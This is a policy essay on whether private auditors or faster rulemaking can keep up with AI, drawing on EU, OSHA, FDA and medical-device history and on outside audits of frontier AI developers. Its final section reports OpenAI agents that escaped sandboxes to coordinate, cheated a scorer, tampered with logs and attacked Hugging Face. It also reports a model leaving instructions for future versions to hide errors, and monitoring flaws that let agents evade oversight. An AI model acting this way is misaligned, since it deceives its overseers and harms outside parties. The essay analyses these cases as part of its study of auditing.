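The European Union has the longest record of trying to regulate AI with a general law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

Political negotiation took up most of those three years and three months. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states had to agree on a text, and the technology changed during the negotiations. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the negotiators argued until December 2023 about how strictly to regulate the models behind such products. Private auditors could not have settled that argument, because it was about what the law should require.

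The Act imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. It originally scheduled most of these duties for August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 in a package of amendments known as the Omnibus. If these dates hold, the duties will start to apply between six and a half and a little over seven years after the Commission proposed them, close to OSHA's average.

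The main official reason for the postponement was that the harmonised standards, which would give companies a presumption of conformity, were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline and by late 2025 were aiming for the end of 2026.

Each of the usual causes of delay played some part:

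- The organisations work by consensus. National delegations have to agree on a draft, collect comments on it and vote, and the Commission must then accept the result before the standard has full legal effect.
- The committees had to specify things that nobody had standardised before, such as how to test a recruitment system for bias or how robust it should be.
- Companies wanted more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, partly because the standards were missing.

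This example counts against the view that delegation is fast. The EU had already handed the technical details to private organisations, and the longest wait was for those organisations to finish. Supporters of a regulatory market can reply that competing auditors don't have to agree on a common text, so one of them could start work without waiting for the others. But the auditors would still need a valid test for bias, and the regulator would have to compare several methods instead of approving one.

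Legislators can also move quickly when they want to. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties it postponed would have applied. The Omnibus took about eight months to pass, whereas the AI Act itself took more than three years.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The high-risk rules mainly govern how companies use AI, rather than frontier models themselves. For general-purpose models, the EU used a faster method. The Act set broad duties, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks", and called for a code of practice to explain how developers could meet those duties.

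Work on the code began at the end of September 2024. Independent experts wrote three public drafts and took comments from developers, academics and civil-society groups. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late but only a little over nine months after work began. The developers' duties began on schedule in August 2025, although the Commission's power to fine them started a year later.

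This was possible partly because the Act was already law, so nobody had to reopen the biggest political questions. A small group of experts also controlled the text and could choose between competing comments without waiting for everyone to agree. Finally, the code leaves much of the hardest technical work to the developers, who write their own safety frameworks and define what level of risk they consider acceptable. The document could therefore be finished even though some of the necessary knowledge is still missing.

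The drawback is weaker legal force. Developers don't have to sign the code. Meta refused to, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing gives a developer a recognised way to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but not the full presumption of conformity that such a standard would bring. A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission then has to judge its safeguards individually.

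The code is the European example that best supports separating goals from methods. But the Commission organised it, public officials will enforce it, and it needed no licensed auditors.

### The American chip-export rule

The US Department of Commerce issued a rule on the export of advanced AI chips in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three groups and limited how many chips most of them could buy. It also restricted exports of the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that the FRONTIER Act uses for a frontier developer.

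Rulemaking procedure caused hardly any delay. GAO notes that notice and comment does not apply to rules about military or foreign affairs, and Congress has separately exempted most export controls from it. The department issued an interim final rule and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its requirements.

On 13 May, two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, and some of the countries facing limits had opposed the rule. The administration also considered it too bureaucratic.

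The rule lasted four months and never fully applied, for reasons unrelated to technical expertise. A private auditor could check where a company's chips went, but only a government can decide which countries should have them. A new president could also abolish a licensing scheme that an agency created by regulation. A scheme written into statute by Congress would be harder to abolish, though an unsympathetic administration could still refuse to license anyone.

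### How far AI moves in the meantime

Whether a delay of two years or seven is too long depends on how much the technology changes in that time. One rough indicator is how often the leading model changes. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first in the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on a range of tests. By 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken both.

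A new leader doesn't have to be much better than the old one, so measuring what the models can do is more informative. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon" by giving it tasks that take skilled people different lengths of time. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time at about three months since 2024, compared with roughly seven months over a longer period starting in 2019. Later estimates are mostly around four months. In May 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80% success rate.

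The table applies two of these rates to three possible delays. Its last row is based on a new leading model every three months, a much slower pace than in September 2026.

| | 1 year | 2 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings, at one every 4 months | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| Growth in time horizon | 8 times | 64 times | About 2.1 million times |
| Doublings, at one every 7 months | 1.7 | 3.4 | 12 |
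| Growth in time horizon | 3.3 times | 11 times | About 4,100 times |
| New leading models, at one every 3 months | 4 | 8 | 28 |

Suppose a model can do one-hour tasks today. At the faster rate, its successors could do eight-hour tasks after one year and 64-hour tasks after two. After seven years, they could do tasks that would take a person about a thousand working years, a length that is hard to interpret. These figures extrapolate a trend and are not a forecast, since the trend could slow well before then. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and a longer time horizon does not translate directly into more danger.

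The first two columns still show a problem for detailed rules. Suppose an agency takes two years to finish a rule requiring developers to run a particular test of hacking ability. If the trend continued, models would have gone through six doublings by then, and the test might be so easy that every new model passed it. A licensing scheme can have the same problem at the start, since the FRONTIER Act's fixed deadlines alone add up to about two years before an auditor's first report.

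Some rules, such as a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours or to give inspectors access, work about as well for strong models as for weak ones. Rules become obsolete when they name a test, a computing threshold or a specific safeguard, so the argument that rulemaking is too slow mainly supports keeping those details out of regulations.

Updating rules is probably a bigger problem than writing them. In the early 1970s OSHA adopted many existing private standards under a special power that let it skip public comment. GAO found that the vast majority of them had not changed since, even though technology had. The EPA, by contrast, must by law review certain air-pollution standards at least every eight years, but a test of a frontier model would need review far more often.

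### Can governments write rules faster?

Critics of licensing can reply that governments should fix rulemaking instead of working around it. Some evidence suggests this would help. Nine of OSHA's 58 standards had timetables set by Congress or the courts, and they took an average of 55 months, about half as long as the others. Congress had also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference.

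A more specialised agency might be faster too. The Mine Safety and Health Administration regulates a single industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, so its staff already know a lot about the workplaces they write rules for. Courts also hold its rules to a less demanding test than OSHA's. An agency for frontier AI would regulate only a few companies, but it would need enough experts to understand them.

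Other shortcuts sacrifice some legal security. Two of OSHA's 58 standards later failed completely, and OSHA had hurried both of them:

- The quickest of all, at 15 months, set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once. A federal court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each existing limit left workers at significant risk, or that each new one reduced the risk as far as feasible.
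- OSHA took just one year to turn its ergonomics proposal into a final standard. Congress then overturned it.

The ergonomics standard might have failed anyway, since opposition to it was political. The exposure limits are a clearer warning, because OSHA saved time by skipping the substance-by-substance analysis that the court later required.

OSHA can also issue an emergency standard, which applies immediately but needs a permanent replacement within six months. It must show that workers face "grave danger" and that the standard is necessary. OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down five of them at least in part. In 1983, for example, OSHA estimated that a stricter limit on asbestos for six months would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but a court found the projections too uncertain.

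OSHA did not try again until the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 it required large employers to make their staff get vaccinated or tested, and the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022. An AI regulator would probably find it even harder to prove a grave danger, since the feared catastrophe has not happened and there are no decades of medical data to extrapolate from. Congress could set a lower standard of proof, as the FRONTIER Act partly does by letting the Secretary of Commerce issue provisional orders.

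GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) notes that exceptions to the ordinary procedure sometimes let agencies skip the proposal stage. For one of the 16 rules in GAO's earlier study, on ozone-depleting substances, the FDA published a proposal and a final rule on the same day, less than a year after starting work. This approach suits rules that hardly anyone will contest. For a disputed AI rule, an agency would have to convince a court that the exception applied, and if it failed, the court could strike down the whole rule. Guidance avoids most of this risk but creates no new duties.

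The most promising alternative is an outcome-based rule, which specifies what companies must achieve but not how. OSHA has had one since 1970, the "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA used it against Walmart after a crowd of about 2,000 shoppers trampled a worker to death in 2008. No OSHA standard covered crowds at sales, but the clause already applied when the accident happened, so OSHA didn't need to make a new rule first.

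However, OSHA has to prove that the industry recognised the hazard and that the employer failed to take reasonable measures. Proving this takes a lot of staff time and may be impossible when a hazard is just emerging. Emerging hazards are the ones people worry about most with frontier AI. A legislature could drop the requirement that a hazard be recognised, but then developers would have little idea what the law expected of them until somebody took them to court.

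An outcome-based rule still needs someone to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Hadfield and Clark would give that job to a licensed private regulator, while ARI would give it to government examiners. Either could update its tests without a new rulemaking if the law allowed it. Keeping the methods out of the regulation accounts for most of the time saved, and a government can do that whether a private regulator or its own examiners choose the methods.

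## Does delegation save time? Medical devices in the United States and Europe

Once a government has rules in place, someone still has to examine each product, which can take months. Medical devices are a good test of whether private examiners are faster, because both the United States and the European Union use private examiners for them. The US regulator lets private organisations review some lower-risk devices but makes the final decision itself. In the EU, private certifiers decide whether most of the riskier devices can go on sale.

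### Private reviewers in the United States

Most medical devices that the FDA reviews go through a procedure called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For example, the maker of a new infrared thermometer would compare the thermometer's accuracy and intended use with those of an existing one.

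In 1997 Congress let manufacturers send some of these submissions to private reviewers, mainly to make the process quicker and more efficient. According to FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report*, a submission then goes through up to four stages:

1. The private reviewer examines the file, has the manufacturer fix any deficiencies, and sends the FDA a recommendation.
2. The FDA checks whether it has enough information to decide. If it doesn't, it puts the submission on hold and asks for more.
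3. The reviewer gets the missing information from the manufacturer and replies.
4. The FDA makes the final decision.

The FDA has 30 days for its part, not counting holds. It also decides who may review. A reviewer must have staff qualified in every scientific discipline its submissions involve, renew its recognition every three years, and undergo periodic audits. Private reviewers cannot review the riskiest devices, such as permanent implants and machines that keep patients alive.

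### Did decisions come faster?

The table compares third-party submissions with those manufacturers sent directly to the FDA. The figures for direct submissions come from the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). Both total times include the days manufacturers spent answering questions. The years are US fiscal years, which begin in October.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
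|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party submissions | 77 | 68 | 67 |
| Direct submissions | 3,857 | 3,554 | 3,966 |
| Average total time, third-party | 158 days | 149 days | 141 days |
| FDA's share of that time | 31 days | 29 days | 41 days |
| Average total time, direct | 141 days | 144 days | 141 days |
| FDA's share of that time | 75 days | 75 days | 76 days |

Third-party review roughly halved the time that submissions spent with the FDA. But when the private reviewers' own time is included, manufacturers waited at least as long on average as they would have on the direct route. The third-party average for 2025 will probably rise, because six of that year's 67 submissions were still undecided when the FDA compiled the figures.

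A few very slow cases account for some of this. In 2023, half of the third-party submissions took at most 109 days, and one took 743. On the direct route, 40% took at most 97 days and 60% took at most 155, so a typical submission took about the same time on either route.

The comparison covers different mixes of submissions. The direct submissions include complex devices that private reviewers may not handle, which should make the direct route look slower. But they also include changes to existing devices that qualify for a special 30-day review, and these should make it look faster. An FDA official once compared similar submissions and found that third-party ones gained clearance at over three times the rate of direct ones, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA's Third-Party Review Program*. However, he may have counted only from the day the FDA received them, which would leave out the private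 review.

Manufacturers don't seem convinced that the private route is faster. They used it for about 9% of submissions in 2008, but for less than 2% between 2023 and 2025. *Third-party reviews of 510(k) applications trending nearly flat since 2018* (McCarty, 2022) notes that the programme has had only a modest effect on the FDA's workload.

The FDA could also speed up the direct route. MedTech Dive reports that a draft agreement between the agency and the industry would lower the target for 510(k) decisions from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032. The FDA may not meet that target, though, since it missed its goal for total decision time in 2024.

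### Why the FDA repeated the reviews

Delegation saves little time if the regulator repeats the third party's review, as the FDA routinely did. In 2018 the FDA published a plan to stop this. Its goal was that by the end of fiscal year 2021, at least 85% of third-party submissions would need no substantive re-review.

The plan gives two main reasons for the duplication. First, the law had made some complex devices eligible for private review while excluding some simple ones. Congress let the FDA correct this in 2017. Second, FDA reviewers could look up the history of similar devices in confidential databases and ask experienced colleagues, while private reviewers lacked that knowledge. The FDA promised private reviewers more training, templates and a way to put questions to its experts, but it couldn't share other companies' secrets. According to Booz Allen's independent assessment of the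 FDA, the agency also gave its own staff a checklist for deciding when to repeat a review.

The FDA still has good reason to check private reviewers' recommendations. Between 2023 and 2025 the reviewers recommended clearance for all 205 third-party submissions that reached a final outcome. The FDA cleared 175 of them and refused nine, which could have gone on sale if the reviewers' recommendations had been final. Most of the others were withdrawn. Reviewers have manufacturers fix problems before they send anything to the FDA, so recommending clearance every time doesn't prove that they were lenient.

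The market for private reviewers is also very small. The FDA's latest report lists nine organisations, but two of them handled about 96% of the submissions between 2023 and 2025. With so little work, the other seven may struggle to keep skilled reviewers, and manufacturers may avoid the programme because they doubt the reviewers' quality. The number of licensed auditors is therefore a poor guide to how many could take on a difficult case.

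### How Europe certifies devices

The EU delegates more than the United States does. For most devices riskier than an ordinary bandage, the manufacturer chooses and pays a private notified body, which audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines its technical files. If the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can sell the device throughout the EU without approval from a government agency.

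For many years this system was known for speed. A 2016 BMJ study by Thomas Hwang and colleagues examined 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe. Of the 206 that also reached the US market, 63% were approved in Europe first. But about 27% of the devices approved first in Europe later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States.

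This suggests that Europe was faster partly because it examined devices less thoroughly. It doesn't show that private examiners are worse than public ones, because the legal tests differed too. For high-risk devices, the FDA generally wanted evidence that the device helped patients, while European law often required only that it was safe and performed as the manufacturer intended. A public agency applying the European test might have been just as quick and missed just as many problems.

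### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of the European system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. In 1997 PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body.

TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system, the company's procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They didn't test finished implants or look at the business records, which could have revealed that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

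PIP was filling most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told the police that his staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived.

PIP had been deceiving its auditors for more than a decade when the fraud came to light. French surgeons reported that its implants kept rupturing, and in March 2010 inspectors from the national health-products agency visited the factory and found that PIP was using unapproved gel. The agency took the implants off the market the same month.

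An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants, including about 30,000 in France and 47,000 in Britain. In December 2011 the French government advised women to have the implants removed even if they had no symptoms. A British expert review concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that they caused cancer. In 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud. Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

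TÜV Rheinland could have made unannounced visits or tested implants, but European law didn't require it to do either routinely. It mostly checked whether PIP had suitable procedures on paper. This kind of audit can help an honest company find its mistakes but is a weak defence against one that lies.

Government inspectors had found serious manufacturing failures at PIP much earlier. The FDA inspected the company's factory in 2000 because PIP wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the United States, and it sent a warning letter about the failures. The inspection concerned a different product and did not uncover the industrial gel, but the letter was public and would have given a European auditor good reason to look more closely.

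### Stricter rules and fewer certifiers

After the scandal, national and EU experts inspected the notified bodies together, and the number of bodies fell from about 80 to fewer than 60. In 2017 the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation, which required manufacturers to provide better clinical evidence and undergo an unannounced factory audit at least once every five years. Every notified body also had to apply for designation again, under stricter conditions.

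The regulation thus gave each certifier more work while reducing the number of certifiers. No certifier was designated under it until January 2019, and only about 20 were ready when it took effect in May 2021. Some of the old certifiers had decided not to apply, and Brexit removed the British ones.

By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,000 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. More than 20,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. Getting a new certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. The notified bodies caused some of the delay, but many manufacturers also contributed by sending in incomplete applications.

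The EU responded by extending the deadlines. It had already postponed the start of the regulation by a year because of the pandemic. In 2023 it let most devices with old certificates stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, if the manufacturer applied for a new certificate in time. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the repeated extensions to the notified bodies' lack of capacity. According to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*, the European Commission also wanted to prevent shortages of devices.

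Some devices may therefore not meet the new standards until more than eleven years after the EU adopted them. Patients lose out because new devices reach them later and older devices stay in use without the closer examination that lawmakers wanted after PIP. The EU could have refused to extend the deadlines, but hospitals might then have run out of devices they needed. A government that depends on private certifiers can find it hard to insist on strict standards when there are too few certifiers.

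The number of notified bodies has since recovered to about 50. This suggests that the shortage was partly transitional, and that the EU could have avoided some of it by designating the bodies before setting deadlines for manufacturers.

### The reform proposed in December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that an official evaluation had found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices.

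The European Commission's 2025 proposal would end the five-year limit on certificates. Notified bodies would instead review devices periodically, depending on their risk, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Manufacturers could also rely more on data from equivalent devices and on non-clinical evidence. Notified bodies would have to complete assessments within set time limits, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025). Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules* describes a separate draft regulation on the bodies' timelines, quotations and cost transparency.

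Some of these changes could save time at little risk. If a simple device has worked well for 20 years, a full renewal every five years probably achieves less than a close look at complaints about it. Loosening the evidence rules is riskier, because the EU tightened them after earlier failures. Deadlines for notified bodies won't create more examiners, so an overloaded body could meet its deadline by turning clients away or examining each device less thoroughly.

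The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the main proposal. In March 2026, *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) forecast adoption by that summer, while Amand-Eeckhout still described the plan as a proposal.

### What carries over to AI

The FDA's experience suggests that a private audit saves time only if the government is prepared to rely on it. If the Secretary of Commerce's staff had to repeat a licensed auditor's tests before acting on a warning under the FRONTIER Act, the government would pay for the same expertise twice and have to wait for both rounds of tests. But if the staff never checked the auditor's work, they could miss the AI equivalent of the nine devices that the FDA refused.

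The European shortage also looks relevant because the FRONTIER Act would require the government to approve every element of an auditor's plan, which could leave very few auditors at first. However, AI would need far fewer audits, since only a handful of developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, while thousands of manufacturers needed new device certificates. Two or three good auditing firms might be enough to start with.

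An AI developer could deceive its auditor much as PIP did, by submitting one version of a model and releasing another, or by changing the safeguards after the audit. An auditor could guard against this by testing the model that customers use, without warning the developer. This would be easier than testing implants, which usually have to be cut open or broken, because an auditor can question a model thousands of times without damaging it. It would be harder for models used only inside the company, since the auditor would depend on the developer for access.

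Device reviewers also benefit because a device's design often stays the same for years. A five-month review therefore takes up a small part of the device's life, and the certificate remains useful for a long time. Frontier AI changes much faster. If its time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow roughly 10 to 23 times during the 13 to 18 months that a European device certificate typically took.

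The 510(k) procedure is also quick partly because reviewers can compare a device with an older one. Comparison works less well for AI, because a new model may have a dangerous ability that no earlier model had. It can also miss risk that builds up gradually, since each model may be only slightly riskier than the last while the tenth is much riskier than the first.

Delay would also affect AI differently. A manufacturer usually can't sell a device until the review is finished, so patients wait for a product that might help them. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require an auditor's approval before release, so a slow audit would leave people exposed to a model that nobody outside the company had properly assessed. Requiring approval first would solve this, but releases would then have to wait for audits. Auditors could shorten the wait by working alongside developers during training, as California's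 plan suggests, instead of starting when the model is finished.

### Is there a shortage under the EU AI Act?

It is too early to tell whether delegation will save time under the EU AI Act. The Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed the requirements for those systems, so most companies don't need certificates yet. A queue like the one for medical devices would probably not form until shortly before the new deadlines.

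Demand for outside assessment may also be smaller. Most providers of high-risk systems, including those that make hiring software, can assess themselves. Notified bodies are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already require outside certification. Medical devices are a large part of that second group, and Medical Device Network reports that the Commission's December 2025 proposal would take them out of the Act's high-risk scope. If lawmakers reject that change, some of the bodies that fell behind on ordinary device certificates would have to assess AI as well.

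Even a severe shortage would not directly delay checks on frontier models, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models without using notified bodies.

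## Can auditors measure frontier AI well enough?

Letting auditors change their tests without a new rulemaking saves time only if they know which tests to run. Auditors of AI systems may have to invent a method while using it. Until recently there was little evidence of how well outsiders could do this at a frontier developer. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI let a few researchers work inside its offices, and their reports provide some evidence.

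### What an assessment has to establish

An adequacy assessment of a frontier developer has to answer at least four questions, which all require different access.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| What harmful things can the model do? | The model without its safeguards, plus enough time and computing to get its best performance |
| Would the safeguards stop it? | The filters and monitoring systems in actual use, with their code and records of past alarms |
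| Could somebody steal the model, or could the model break out of a test environment? | The company's infrastructure and security settings, usually on site |
| How does the company use its models internally, and does it follow its own rules? | Internal logs, records of decisions, and conversations with staff |

Most outside evaluators can make progress only on the first question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most had only black-box access in December 2025, meaning they could send a model requests and read its answers, as any customer can. If the model refuses a dangerous request, such a test can't show what it would do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

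The Hugging Face attack shows why the other questions matter. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An auditor could have tested every OpenAI product on sale without seeing it. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an auditor examines one part of a company and draws conclusions about the whole.

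Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports the view of Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors with a million documents get no more done than auditors with none, because they mainly need access to people.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that a developer's safeguards work, even if one read the company's own summary and the other spent months trying to defeat the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

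At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and its conclusions mostly cover a particular system. At AAL-2, it sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. It takes still less for granted at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4 it can rule out that the company deceived it about anything important.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring system catches 95% of dangerous actions by its AI agents. An AAL-1 auditor might review the developer's test results and check that they support the claim. An AAL-2 auditor might attack the system and ask the engineers where it fails. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that the audited system is the one the developer uses, not a better one prepared for the audit.

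Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They say one of the first audits to reach it was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models could sabotage the company's work. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. So a developer that tried to deceive its auditors, as PIP did with its breast implants, could probably still succeed.

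The 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim, include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all gain work if auditing spread. That is a reason for caution about their recommendations, but they also criticise current practice in their own profession. They found that most assessments were one-offs under confidential contracts, and that companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators reassess them. Some companies' reports did not name the evaluators.

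An audit can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the model or the software around it. One proposed remedy is to attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The FRONTIER Act's supplemental reports have a similar purpose, but they depend on the auditor learning that something has changed.

### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

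METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an early test of what outsiders can find out. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and contracted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for six days rather than the two originally planned, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of their report.

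The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had put about 1,200 of them in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to communicate on a shared message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they developed a universal method of cheating within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the test's scorer to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

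The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. This matters because hiding the solutions better would not stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91 (Fortune, 2026).

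However, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, too many for three people to read. Working eight hours a day for all six days, each investigator would have had to read about eight messages a minute and nothing else. They used AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, which consumed the $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. TNW reports that Greenblatt called the result a "slop-vestigation".

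This method had several weaknesses:

- The AI readers often left out key details, made mistakes or sounded too confident, according to Greenblatt, whom Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)
- A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators accepted that it might have deceived them on purpose, according to TNW.
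- Some of the records were false. Noze gives the share of spoofed transcripts as 7% of those the investigators examined.
- OpenAI chose the period they investigated, 7 to 13 July.

A later disclosure makes GPT-5.6 Sol look like a worse choice of reader. During its training, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This doesn't mean the model misled the investigators, but one from another developer would have been safer, at least for checking a sample of the messages.

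The investigators disclosed these limits and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their work shows that outsiders can reconstruct an incident in some detail within days. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can find a danger in advance, because the investigators already knew that something had gone wrong and roughly when.

#### Finding faults before anyone exploits them

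A second exercise comes closer to what a licensed auditor would do. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally. They had access to code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another may have let OpenAI's Codex coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with their user's full permissions.

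Two people found these faults in three weeks, which is probably the best evidence so far that outsiders can assess safeguards usefully. It also shows how much such assessments depend on access, because no customer could have examined this system from outside. But finding some faults doesn't show how many remain. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected the safeguards in use, but the two organisations had not verified this.

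The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups could not disclose the redacted material on their own. They expected later evaluations to be more transparent.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising "employee-like" access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month, recommended that such assessments run continuously and produce detailed public reports at least every three months. The paper also recommended covering how companies monitor their internal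 agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend.

OpenAI published its own priorities for assessors, covering four areas to test and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is normal practice for security flaws, since early publication could help attackers.

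On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms. The table summarises the main differences.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff |
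| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour and alarms from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks; selected models, tests and safety documents; a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
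| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety |

Apollo's assessment is the most ambitious. It will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred inside the company, and whether it would show up in the models' reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the arrangement. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency".

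That right could be quite valuable. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, for instance in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions, so readers would at least know there was a gap. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

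#### What the critics object to

Most of the criticism is that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

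Letting a company choose which employees an auditor interviews would make the assessment less informative as well as less independent. An auditor doesn't know in advance which employee noticed a strange result that never reached a report. The people a company selects may be honest and expert and still share its management's blind spots. An employee with a complaint may also stay silent if the company would find out that they had talked to the auditor.

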